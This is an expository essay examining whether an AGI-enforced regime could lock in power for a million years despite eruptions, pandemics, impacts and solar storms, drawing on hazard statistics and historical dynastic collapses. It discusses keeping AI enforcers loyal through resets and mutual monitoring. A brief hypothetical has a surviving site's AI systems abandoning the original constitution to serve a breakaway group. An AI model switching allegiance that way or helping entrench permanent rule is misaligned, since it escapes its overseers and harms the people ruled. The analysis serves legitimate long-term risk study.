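# Whether an AI-run regime could survive natural catastrophes for a million years

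## The claim that an AI-run regime could outlast natural catastrophes

An AI-run regime is a government in which artificial intelligence does the essential work of ruling, including defence and policing. No such regime exists, but several writers on the long-term future argue that a powerful state could build one and that it could then stay in power for a million years or more. In that time it would have to survive asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions, ice ages, pandemics and solar storms. Much smaller disasters have helped to bring down governments, so these writers need to explain why an AI-run regime would be different.

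A regime consists of those who hold power, the goals they enforce and their means of enforcing them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do, from governing and policing to repairing a power station. Lock-in is a state in which an important feature of the future, such as who rules or by what values, has become very unlikely to change. The fullest case for million-year rule is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It counts a feature as locked in when its long-run outcome was once uncertain but only a much smaller set of outcomes still has any real chance. By that definition, human extinction is also a kind of lock-in.

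The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for the same research organisation, describes how AGI might lock in a government in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant power adopts a constitution and builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The power gives the AGI authority over military and police forces made up of AI systems and robots, and stores copies of the AGI in several locations in case it loses one. From time to time it starts up the original version to check whether the AI systems now in charge still have the goals they began with.

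No regime or state on record has come close to lasting a million years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, puts the average lifespan of a state at about 326 years, according to Open Forum's *Goliath's curse*. A million years is some 3,000 times as long. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The sample covered 324 states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), but five millennia is only half of one per cent of a million years. The largest impacts and eruptions are so rare that no government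 has ever faced one, and no study of past governments can show how a regime would fare in them.

An earlier debate about durable tyranny centered on politics rather than nature. In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the Soviet and Maoist systems softened or fell because reformers succeeded the old leaders and because richer, freer countries discredited the system among its own elite. He concluded that a world government in control of its succession might last far longer. He discussed disasters only briefly, writing that such governments are worse at foreseeing catastrophes because officials fear to report bad news, but better at handling the ones they take seriously because they can commandeer resources.

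Finnveden and colleagues consider the question for a world with AGI. They list four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They argue that a worldwide regime staffed by loyal AI systems could avoid all four. Natural catastrophe would then be one of the few remaining threats, and they discuss it in a short section.

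### The argument, hazard by hazard

An AI-run regime that consists largely of software could survive an earthquake, a flood or another local disaster by keeping copies of itself elsewhere. It could store its AI systems, its records and the materials for rebuilding at many sites across the Earth, and replace each site that it loses. This redundancy, which means keeping more copies of something essential than the regime needs at any one time, works only if the copies fail independently of one another. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once, so that no way of encoding the data inside that machine will save it. If the copies are far enough apart, only a global disaster could destroy them all.

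The claim relies partly on natural catastrophes being rare. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that one will cause human extinction, or a collapse without recovery, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. That risk is low over one century, but a million years contains 10,000 centuries, so if the risk stayed constant, about one such catastrophe would be expected over the whole period. Because rarity alone cannot support a million-year claim, the argument depends mostly on machines surviving events that would destroy human civilisation.

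A regime whose AI systems do all the necessary work can keep functioning through a pandemic however many people fall ill, because germs do not infect computers. Finnveden and colleagues add that future medicine would probably make pandemics much easier to contain. They also consider computer viruses. Somebody would have to write a deliberate one, and the regime could stop people from doing so. A virus might also arise by accident, as biological diseases evolve when cells and viruses make occasional mistakes in copying genetic material. But digital error correction, which stores data with enough repetition to detect and repair such mistakes, can push the rate of copying errors close to zero. AI systems in different places would still vary because they have different experiences, but Finnveden and colleagues expect regular testing and resetting to catch any fault that began to spread.

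Impacts and giant eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for some years, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. An AI-run regime could do without harvests as long as it had electricity, which it could draw from nuclear reactors or from a stock of electrical or chemical energy large enough to last until the sky clears.

This reply fails for a sufficiently large object, which could melt the Earth's surface. The authors again argue that such events are rare, with better reason than before. The largest asteroid to strike in the last 100 million years, the one that killed the dinosaurs, did its worldwide damage mainly through the atmosphere, and much larger ones are much rarer still. They think future technology would probably also allow the regime to detect and deflect dangerous asteroids. They infer that the regime could last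 at least millions of years. It would have to settle other planets only to survive for billions of years, as the Sun changes.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and the point about sunlight is strong, but the choice of hazards is a weakness. Finnveden and colleagues start from estimates of what could wipe out humanity, then show that machines lack the human weaknesses involved. A list that started from the weaknesses of machines would be different. For example, a severe solar storm does little direct harm to people on the ground but can disable power grids. They do not discuss solar storms or ice ages in their section on natural disasters. Computing sites also need replacements for worn-out pumps and chips, and reactors need fuel, so the regime must be able to produce these during the dark years or have stockpiled enough beforehand. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that AGI is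 by definition able to do any work that people do, including manufacturing, but the mines and factories it would need might not survive the catastrophe.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the section on natural disasters, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the regime would last indefinitely if nothing outside disturbed it. Its AI systems would keep the same goals, and internal conflict wouldn't weaken it. Finnveden and colleagues defend this assumption elsewhere, mostly by proposing that the regime often reset its AI systems to versions it has tested and have some systems monitor others.

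They also assume that the regime has uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, so no rival could take advantage of a catastrophe. A government that has lost half its sites may have time to recover if it has no rivals, but it may never recover if a competitor has lost only a quarter. MacAskill allows that a single country could lock in its own government without ruling the world, but showing that such a regime could survive catastrophes would require a further argument about its neighbours.

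The AI systems have to be loyal, and researchers disagree about how achievable that is. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think permanent loyalty is much easier to secure from AI than from human supporters. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will escape authoritarian control and leave authoritarian states less secure.

Finally, the regime must not need people. If it still relied on human technicians, or if its goals required it to keep a human population alive, famine and disease would threaten it, and the replies about pandemics and sunlight would be much weaker. A regime whose constitution promised to protect its citizens could keep all its computers running through a volcanic winter and still fail to protect those citizens.

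Finnveden and colleagues discuss what would be feasible for a determined and well-resourced actor, but say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. Guesses at the likelihood of lasting totalitarianism have been low. Caplan, on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate isolates the effect of natural disasters or covers a span close to a million years.

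Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument solid on preserving information and defending against outside disruption, including natural disasters. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of change. They are most confident that a regime could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. If it gave up economic growth, new technology and even new philosophy, its AI systems would rarely face a situation that their original goals did not clearly cover.

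Stagnation fits awkwardly with the rest of the case. Asteroid deflection and better pandemic control depend on technology that Finnveden and colleagues place in the future, so the regime would have to develop it before halting progress. They acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that a regime that halted progress too early might never be able to leave the Earth. They do not discuss a second problem, which is that a great catastrophe would end the stagnation. With most of its sites gone and the climate altered, the regime would have to learn and improvise, and they identify continual learning as the most likely way for an AI system's goals to shift. For hard cases, they propose starting several fresh copies of the original AI, briefing each one differently, and letting them compare their judgments. It is far from certain that a damaged regime would still have the computing power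 and time to do this.

MacAskill makes a bolder claim than they do, with much less support. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he grants that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, but replies that society will grow more resilient as technology advances, to the point where "almost any environmental risks could be predicted and managed". He gives this one sentence in a long essay, without figures or discussion of any particular hazard, and his examples are familiar disasters from recorded history rather than asteroid impacts or giant eruptions. He also treats prediction and management together, though a government might forecast an eruption decades ahead and have no means of preventing it. Little of the essay depends on this sentence, since MacAskill's main interest is in whether values persist, which he considers much more important than whether a particular regime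 does. But the sentence should not count as independent support for the claim that a regime could outlast natural catastrophes.

### What counts as survival

MacAskill's distinction between values and regimes raises the question of what makes a regime the same one over time. A government can survive losing its buildings, and a different one can take over with the buildings intact. Political scientists face the same problem in deciding where one regime ends and the next begins. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the set of rules essential for selecting leaders and keeping them in power, and on that basis counts more than 1,900 regimes since 1789. It records a change of regime in Iran in August 1953, when a coup removed the elected prime minister, although the same shah reigned before and after.

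For a regime that is supposed to last a million years, survival of a catastrophe has to mean that it passes three tests:

1. Some working part of the regime remains, with the power and equipment to keep going.
2. That part is still in command of the territory and the forces that the regime controlled, or can regain command of them.
3. It still pursues the goals that the regime had before.

Backup sites, reactors and asteroid defences affect almost only whether a working part of the regime survives. *AGI and Lock-in*, in its argument about natural disasters, assumes what would keep the regime's command and goals intact, namely that its AI systems are loyal, it has no rivals, and it was stable to begin with.

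Suppose an eruption darkens the sky for several years, and one of the regime's sites survives with its reactor running and its AI systems undamaged. But the site has lost its communications, and the robots that police the surviving towns have begun taking orders from a breakaway group. To get spare parts, the site's AI systems agree to serve that group and enforce its laws instead of the old constitution, which ends the regime even though its machines still work.

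## How many catastrophes a million years would bring

In a million years, a regime would probably face dozens of giant volcanic eruptions and about a thousand pandemics as severe as the 1918 influenza, but no asteroid impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Scientists describe how often such events happen by their return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. If the return period is R years, a span of T years contains N = T/R events on average.

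The Poisson model is the usual way to turn this average into a probability. It assumes that an event is equally likely in every year, however long ago the last one was. If the T years are divided into n short slices, each slice has a chance of about N/n of containing an event, so the chance that every slice is empty is (1 − N/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−N), which is the chance of no event in T years. That chance is 37% when N is 1, 5% when N is 3, and effectively zero when N is 59.

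A return period is the average time between events, so it does not show when the next one will occur. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) warn that the term can mislead non-experts, and they prefer to give the chance of an event in the coming year. They estimate a return period of 17,000 years for the largest class of eruptions, and none has occurred in the last 20,000 years. Under the Poisson model, a gap that long has a 31% chance of occurring and does not make an eruption next year more likely. Rougier also said, in a statement quoted by ZME Science (2017), that the long absence does not mean an eruption is overdue.

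### Where the rates come from

Astronomers estimate asteroid impact rates mainly from telescope surveys. They work out how many asteroids pass near the Earth, correcting for those the surveys miss, and calculate how often one would hit. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model from David Nesvorný's group, estimates that there are about 830 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and that one hits every 570,000 to 660,000 years on average, compared with an earlier estimate of 750,000 years. Smaller objects, which mostly do regional damage, hit far more often. The model implies 42 to 52 impacts per million years by objects wider than 140 metres.

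Very large asteroids are too few for that method to work well. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, instead simulated 42,721 known large asteroids, with three copies of each, over a billion years and counted the collisions. They expect two to four impacts by bodies wider than 10 km in that time. The range depends on how asteroids drift under the faint recoil from the heat they give off. The higher figure fits the known population better. They left out comets, so the total impact rate must be somewhat higher.

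Estimates of asteroid impact rates are unlikely to change much. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight decades of estimates for objects wider than 140 metres and found that recent ones are close to a figure from 1958, although astronomers have discovered thousands more asteroids since then. Estimates for objects wider than 1 km have varied more.

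Eruption rates are much less certain. A magnitude 8 eruption, or super-eruption, ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material. Rougier and colleagues began with a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. Many old eruptions have left no known trace, so for each size they used only the period in which the record looked complete, roughly the last 2,000 years for most sizes and the full 100,000 for the largest. They then fitted one smooth curve to all sizes, which gave the 17,000-year return period for super-eruptions, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

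The previous estimate, made in 2004 from 42 eruptions over 36 million years, was one super-eruption every 45,000 to 714,000 years, or between 1.4 and 22 per million years. Rougier and colleagues object that erosion and burial have hidden many eruptions from so long ago, and that eruption rates may shift over millions of years as the Earth's plates move. The second objection also applies to their own figure, because a million years is ten times the span they studied. Their data also contain only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, though they suspect about eight more are undiscovered. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, obtained a longer record by tracing volcanic sulphur through an Antarctic ice core, but it covers only a fifth of a million years.

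The record for pandemics is shorter still. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 with a known duration and death toll, they measured intensity as deaths per year relative to world population. Their corrected estimate is that, at today's rate of new outbreaks, a pandemic at least as intense as that of 1918 would occur once every 879 years on average. Their original figure, before the journal's *Correction for Marani et al.* (2023), was 400 years.

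They estimate that this rate varies. The return period was 181 years around 1918, and it would fall from its present level to 292 years if new diseases emerged three times as often as now. They also found that frequency falls slowly as intensity rises. If their curve holds beyond the events they studied, a pandemic ten times as intense as that of 1918 would come about every 4,500 years, or about 220 times in a million years. Four centuries of data are a weak basis for that extrapolation, since the rate depends on how people live, travel and keep animals.

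The remaining rates are rougher. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists a return period of 32 million years for flood basalts, which are outpourings of lava far larger than any eruption in recorded history, and one of 100 million years for dangerous nearby supernovae. The first figure comes from a 1988 study and the second from a 2011 study. Ice ages have followed a cycle of about 100,000 years for most of the last million years. Changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of that cycle, so the Poisson model does not apply, and a long-lived regime should expect several ice ages. A simple count gives at least five extreme solar particle storms in the past 10,000 years, including those of 774 and 993 CE. These storms leave spikes of radiocarbon in tree rings, but scientists have not yet measured every year of that period, so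 the true number may be higher.

| Event | Return period (years) | Range (years) | Expected number in a million years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact, 1 km or wider | 640,000 | 570,000–660,000 | 1.6 | *NEOMOD 3* |
| Asteroid impact, 10 km or wider | about 330 million | 250–500 million | 0.003 | Nesvorný and colleagues |
| Magnitude 8 eruption | 17,000 | 5,200–48,000 | 59 (21–190) | Rougier and colleagues |
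| Flood basalt | 32 million | 20–32 million | 0.03–0.05 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Glacial cycle | about 100,000 | 80,000–120,000 | about 10 | approximate length of recent cycles |
| Pandemic as intense as 1918 | 879 | 730–1,081 | 1,140 (930–1,370) | Marani and colleagues |
| Extreme solar particle storm | about 2,000 | 900–6,000 | about 500 (170–1,100) | tally of five known storms |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million | no range given | 0.01 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |

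The ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. The pandemic range, for example, assumes that diseases keep emerging at the 2000 to 2019 rate. For super-eruptions, uncertainty about the rate matters much more than chance. If the rate were exactly 59 per million years, the count would rarely fall outside 44 to 74, but the rate could plausibly be 21 or 190.

### How sturdy the regime would have to be

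Most of these events would not end a well-prepared regime. Let q be the probability that one event of a given kind ends it, whether by destroying every working part, breaking its command or changing its goals. If N events of that kind are expected, the expected number of fatal ones is Nq, and the chance of surviving them all is exp(−Nq). For the regime to survive with probability S, q can be at most −ln(S)/N.

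For a 90% chance of surviving a million years of super-eruptions, the regime's chance of falling in each eruption must be no more than about 0.18%, or one in 560. This limit comes from dividing 0.105, the approximate size of the natural logarithm of 0.9 (which is negative), by the 59 expected eruptions. The limit would be about one in 1,800 if the true return period is 5,200 years, and about one in 200 if it is 48,000 years.

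The limits are much stricter for common events. If severe pandemics were the only danger, each could have no more than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of ending the regime. The corresponding limit would be about 1 in 4,700 for solar storms and 1 in 15 for 1 km impacts. When all hazards are counted together, their Nq values must add up to no more than 0.105. If that total were divided equally among super-eruptions, pandemics, solar storms, ice ages and 1 km impacts, the limit for a single super-eruption would fall to about 1 in 2,800.

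The formula treats the regime as equally strong before each event. In practice, a regime might learn from one disaster and prepare better for the next, or a second disaster might strike before it had recovered. If super-eruptions occur every 17,000 years on average, about 6% of them would be followed by another within a thousand years. A regime that needed a thousand years to rebuild would therefore face a second super-eruption while rebuilding about three times in a million years, and a severe pandemic during most of its recoveries.

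When q is uncertain, putting its average into the formula understates the chance of survival. Suppose the regime is equally likely to have a sturdy design, which no super-eruption can end, or a fragile one, which each super-eruption has a 10% chance of ending. The average q is 5%, and the formula then gives a 5% chance of survival. The correct answer is about 50%, because the sturdy design always survives and the fragile one almost never does. Over a million years, a regime's prospects therefore depend largely on whether its builders can achieve a sturdy design, and hardly at all on small differences in how well a fragile one performs.

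### Ord's estimate over a million years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* claims that natural disasters are no significant threat, based partly on Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 risk per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving a million years would be 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or 37%. The chance of surviving five million years would be below 1%, although the paper argues for a lifespan of "at least millions of years".

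For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the risk per century would have to be about 1 in 95,000, which is nine or ten times lower than Ord's figure. For a 99% chance, the risk would have to be about a hundred times lower than Ord's figure.

The very largest events are so rare that the regime would probably avoid them. Asteroids wider than 10 km, flood basalts and nearby supernovae add up to about 0.04 expected events in a million years, so even if all of them were fatal, the regime would have about a 96% chance of avoiding them. Most of the danger comes from more frequent events that humanity would usually survive. If super-eruptions accounted for all of Ord's estimated risk, each would have about a 1.7% chance of permanently ending civilisation. An AI-run regime aiming for a 90% chance of surviving the million years would have to cut that to 0.18%.

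An AI-run regime could not lower its risk by making eruptions rarer, so it would have to be sturdier than present civilisation. Forethought argues that it would be, because machines can run without sunlight or harvests, but does not estimate how much sturdier. A ninefold improvement may also be too small, because Ord counts only extinction and collapses from which humanity never recovers. A disaster that ended every government on Earth, and so every regime, would not count if people later rebuilt civilisation.

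### What humanity's survival can prove

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on natural extinction risk from how long *Homo sapiens* has existed, which is at least 200,000 years, because any list of hazards might omit something. If natural causes give a species a constant yearly chance μ of dying out, its chance of lasting t years is exp(−μt). At a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000, humans would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they consider a higher rate almost impossible. They also give a less cautious limit of 1 in 87,000, at which humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving to the present.

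Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens that second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year. Ord's estimate, equivalent to one in a million a year, falls just within it. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The median span of a hominin species is about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and the 18 mass extinctions of the last 541 million years came about 30 million years apart.

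These results are upper limits on the risk, and they are consistent with almost any outcome over a million years. A species with an annual extinction risk of exactly 1 in 870,000 would have a 32% chance of surviving another million years. At 1 in 87,000, its chance would be about 1 in 100,000. The real risk may be far lower than either figure, but two million years of survival is not enough evidence that it is low enough for a 90% chance of surviving one million more.

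Even a tight upper limit on the risk of human extinction would be little guide to the risk of a regime collapsing. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A species can survive as a few scattered bands that don't know about each other, but a regime needs at least one part that can still give orders and have them obeyed. The largest eruption of the last two million years was at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. This is good evidence that people can live through a super-eruption, but no states existed then, so it doesn't show whether a state could survive one.

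A regime of machines could outlast a disease that killed every human being, but some hazards to machines have barely affected people. If extreme solar storms occur once every 2,000 years, about a hundred would have struck during the existence of *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors had no power grids or computers to lose, so their survival is no evidence that an AI-run regime would survive even one.

### Whether survivors undercount disasters

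All estimates based on the past face a further difficulty, which *Anthropic Shadow* (Cirkovic, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) made well known. People can study the Earth's history only if nothing in it prevented them from existing. Disasters severe enough to wipe out observers may therefore be missing from the records of every planet that has observers.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking a planet during some long period, and a 90% chance of killing all potential observers if it strikes. Of 100 such planets, 50 escape the catastrophe and 5 survive it. Observers then live on 55 planets, of which 5, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from that frequency would put it at 9% instead of 50%.

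Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their limits. They modelled the time early humans needed to become able to study their own past, treating that time as partly random. If extinction rates were very high, the few lineages that reached this stage would have reached it unusually fast and would look back on a short history, whereas humans look back on a long one. In the model with a single chance step, the limits changed by less than a factor of two even when the expected pace of development was extremely slow.

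The limits fail only if observers take almost exactly the same long time to develop everywhere, say 195,000 years, with almost no chance of developing sooner. The paper argues that this is implausible, partly because modern human behaviour appeared more than 100,000 years earlier in parts of Africa than in Europe. The limits also agree with extinction rates among other mammals, which have little bearing on whether humans exist to measure them.

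*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) goes further and argues that the effect does not bias estimates at all. The dispute is largely about whether observers should treat their own existence as evidence. If the same catastrophe has a 9% chance of striking a safer planet, the probability that observers exist there and find no catastrophe in their past is 91%, compared with 50% on the dangerous planet above. A clean record is then strong evidence of safety, as it would be in ordinary statistics. Someone who takes the existence of observers for granted would instead compare 99% on the safer planet with 91% on the dangerous one, and would learn very little from a clean record. The first method seems better for estimating risk, because observers are more likely to be alive on a safer planet.

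In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts that the bias is real but argues that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe might be long overdue and that small human actions could set it off.

The dispute makes little difference for most of the hazards in the table. Observers can easily survive a pandemic like that of 1918, a solar storm or a single super-eruption, so the need for surviving observers hardly biases the record of these events. The asteroid rates come mostly from objects that astronomers can see today rather than from past impacts on Earth. The dispute matters more for flood basalts, because their rate comes from the geological record and they may have caused mass extinctions. If the true rate were ten times the recorded one, the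 chance of at least one in a million years would rise from about 3% to 27%.

A long-lived regime would face the same problem when it examined its own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a machine would also have to correct for observer selection if its ability to make an estimate depended on the quantity it was estimating. If each super-eruption had a 2% chance of ending a regime, just over half of all such regimes would survive half a million years and some 30 super-eruptions, and none of the survivors would have a regime-ending eruption in its records. A surviving regime's AI systems might wrongly take this as proof that super-eruptions could not end the regime.

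## How natural disasters have toppled governments

Natural disasters have mostly brought down governments indirectly. A drought or a cold summer leaves a government short of food and money, its forces weaken, and it loses to a rebellion or invasion that it could have beaten in a better year. Most of these steps involve people who need to eat and expect to be paid, so an AI-run regime might avoid some of them. Most governments survive most disasters, however, and some gain power from them.

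### From a failed harvest to a fallen government

China's Ming dynasty fell in 1644 after a moderate volcanic eruption in 1637 and a larger one in 1641, probably at Mount Parker in the Philippines. The dynasty was already at war when the eruptions occurred. In *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) explain how a distant eruption could harm Chinese farmers. Volcanic particles cool the summer by blocking sunlight and can also weaken the monsoon rains, exposing crops to cold and drought in the same growing season.

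A failed harvest threatens a government by leaving its people short of food. Chinese governments sometimes held off famine for several years by opening state granaries, moving grain from other regions, controlling prices and cutting taxes, but these measures used up reserves.

Revenue falls next, because farmers without a crop cannot pay tax in money or grain. This link depends on taxpayers and tax collectors. The late Ming court needed money for relief while fighting the Manchus in the northeast and rebels at home. It had already cut its courier service to save money, and one of the dismissed couriers, Li Zicheng, went on to lead the largest rebel army.

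A government that runs out of money can lose control of its forces, because human soldiers who go hungry or unpaid may desert, mutiny or live by looting. The Ming court owed many of its troops back pay, and deserters joined the rebels. Long wars also give generals control of armies, which they may turn against a distracted court.

After a disaster, ordinary subjects and elites must decide whether to stay loyal. Under the Chinese doctrine of the mandate of heaven, rulers who failed their people lost divine approval, which gave challengers an argument for replacing them. A volcanic eruption could strengthen that argument by causing hunger and by dimming the sun or surrounding it with coloured rings, which people read as omens.

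The last step is a revolt, a coup or an invasion. A revolt needs people willing to fight and a government too weak to stop them, a coup needs disloyal officers, and an invasion needs a foreign rival. The Ming faced both a revolt and an invasion. Li Zicheng took Beijing in April 1644, and the emperor killed himself. Within weeks Wu Sangui, a Ming general who guarded the main pass to the northeast, joined forces with the Manchus, who drove Li out and made Beijing the capital of their Qing dynasty. Bad weather had helped weaken the Ming, but the Manchus could take over only because they had an army ready at the border.

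### Eruptions and the fall of Chinese dynasties

The Ming case might be a coincidence, so Gao and colleagues looked for a wider pattern. They used 56 histories and reference works to list 68 dynasties that fell between 1 and 1911 CE, including many regional kingdoms. Historians disagree about the dates of 44 of these collapses. Some, for example, put the end of the Ming in 1662, when the last serious claimant to the throne died. The researchers used the most commonly cited date for each collapse. For eruptions, they used volcanic sulphate in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica, which records 156 eruptions likely to have affected the climate of the northern hemisphere.

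They then counted the eruptions from ten years before each collapse to two years after it. The window starts ten years before because grain reserves and relief can delay a crisis, and it ends two years after to allow for dating errors. Of the 68 collapses, 62 had at least one eruption in this window.

That figure partly reflects how common eruptions were. There were 156 in 1,915 years, so under a Poisson model, a 13-year window chosen at random has about a 65% chance of containing at least one. Even if eruptions had no effect on dynasties, about 44 of the 68 collapses would be expected to have an eruption in such a window.

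To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers scattered the 68 collapses at random across the period 10,000 times and counted the nearby eruptions each time. The random dates had as many eruptions nearby as the real ones in only about one of every 2,000 trials (p = 0.0005). The association also held at 95% confidence or better in every shorter window they tried. Eruptions between 11 and 25 years before a collapse showed no association with it, which suggests that the effect lasted about a decade.

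A likely weakness of the test is that many of the collapses came close together, in periods when China was divided. The Min kingdom fell in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, for example, so a single eruption could count towards both. If the random dates were not clustered in the same way, the result would look stronger than it is.

In the second part of the study, the researchers examined whether an eruption mattered more when a dynasty was already in trouble. They measured trouble by the number of wars each year, using a record that runs from 850 to 1911 and covers 25 of the collapses. Warfare had usually been high for years before a collapse that few eruptions preceded. When many eruptions preceded a collapse, warfare beforehand tended to be closer to normal, and it rose sharply in the year of the collapse.

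The researchers measured this pattern with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between the amount of volcanic sulphate before a collapse and the amount of warfare in the previous 11 years was −0.407. In years without a collapse, it was −0.066, which is close to zero. A simple explanation is that a dynasty fell when its existing troubles and the new shock together exceeded what it could withstand. If so, the worse its troubles were, the smaller the shock needed to topple it, and a large shock could be enough even without severe troubles.

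Individual dynasties fit this account to different degrees. The Yuan fell in 1368 after the heaviest warfare of the 25 cases and no recorded eruption, so a dynasty could collapse without a volcanic shock. The Western Liao fell in 1211 after large eruptions and much less war. The Ming had both large eruptions and heavy warfare. The correlation of −0.407 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it is based on only 25 cases.

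Historians object to treating eruptions as a general cause of dynastic collapse. Fan Ka Wai, a historian at City University of Hong Kong, told the science magazine Eos that eruptions can also occur while a dynasty is flourishing, and that he did not believe each one contributed to a dynasty's fall. Gao and colleagues accept much of this. They note that no dynasty fell soon after the eruptions of Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 or Tambora in 1815, which were among the largest of the past two thousand years. Even Tambora, however, ejected only about a tenth as much material as the smallest super-eruption. Gao and colleagues reject explanations that rely on climate alone or ignore it. Corruption, poor leadership and disputes over succession also mattered, but are hard to count.

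The word "collapse" also covers very different events. Some dynasties ended in famine and slaughter, while others were replaced by a new ruling family that kept many of the same officials and left the economy largely intact. Even the smoother transitions put new people in command, so they would count as the end of a regime.

Warfare usually fell quickly after a Chinese dynasty collapsed. The researchers suggest that the mandate of heaven helped, because a family that seized power could claim its success proved divine approval. On this view, replacing the dynasty was one way Chinese society adapted to a crisis. A society may recover faster by getting rid of its rulers, so studies of how well societies recover can be misleading about whether regimes survive.

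### Why disasters threaten some rulers more than others

Political scientists have studied modern disasters in more detail, though these are much smaller. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2012) starts from the theory that leaders stay in office by keeping their essential supporters loyal. These supporters make up a large share of the voters in a democracy, but may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

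A leader with few essential supporters can reward each of them with money, jobs or contracts. Those rewards would be too small if divided among the millions of supporters a democratic leader needs, so a democratic leader has to offer things that benefit everyone, such as flood defences and competent rescue services. Supporters who defect from an established dictator also take a risk, because a new ruler may later replace them with people he trusts more.

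The theory predicts that deaths in a disaster will hurt democratic leaders, whose voters expect protection, but make little difference to autocrats, whose inner circle is small and easy to compensate. The disaster itself can still threaten an autocrat, because it can crowd together large numbers of angry, displaced people, making protest easier to organise, and damage the state's ability to watch and punish them. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the junta sent soldiers to break up survivors' camps, including those in schools and monasteries.

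To test these predictions, Quiroz Flores and Smith combined records of 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 with an international disaster database. The database includes any event that kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help. They estimated how each disaster changed a leader's hazard rate, the rate at which sitting leaders lose office.

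In the main model, each disaster in a year multiplies the hazard rate of the most autocratic leaders by exp(0.0386), or about 1.04. Five disasters, which is more than about 90% of countries have in a year, multiply it by exp(5 × 0.0386), or 1.21. This raises the autocrat's risk of removal by about 20%, and 10,000 deaths hardly change that figure. For a democratic leader, five disasters without deaths lower the risk by about 7%, perhaps because the leader has a chance to look competent, while 10,000 deaths nearly double it.

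The increase for autocrats is modest and starts from a low level, since they lose office much less often than democratic leaders do. It also applies to leaders rather than regimes. A junta may dismiss its head after a badly handled flood and continue to rule as before. An AI-run regime with no individual ruler would not face this risk.

Two other studies suggest that disasters rarely remove modern governments by force. In *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues used weather records from 1950 to 2010 instead of damage reports, because damage depends partly on how well a country is governed. They found that floods made leaders more likely to leave office by regular means, such as elections and term limits. Neither floods nor droughts had a significant effect on coups and revolutions.

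*Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* (Ahlerup 2013) examined 212 elections in 58 countries. The party in power was more likely to lose after a year with more disasters, but only in the sample's less democratic countries. The effect disappeared when Ahlerup added countries and years without such an election, which suggests that these governments fell through elections rather than coups. A regime without elections would avoid this danger but would also lack a peaceful outlet for public anger.

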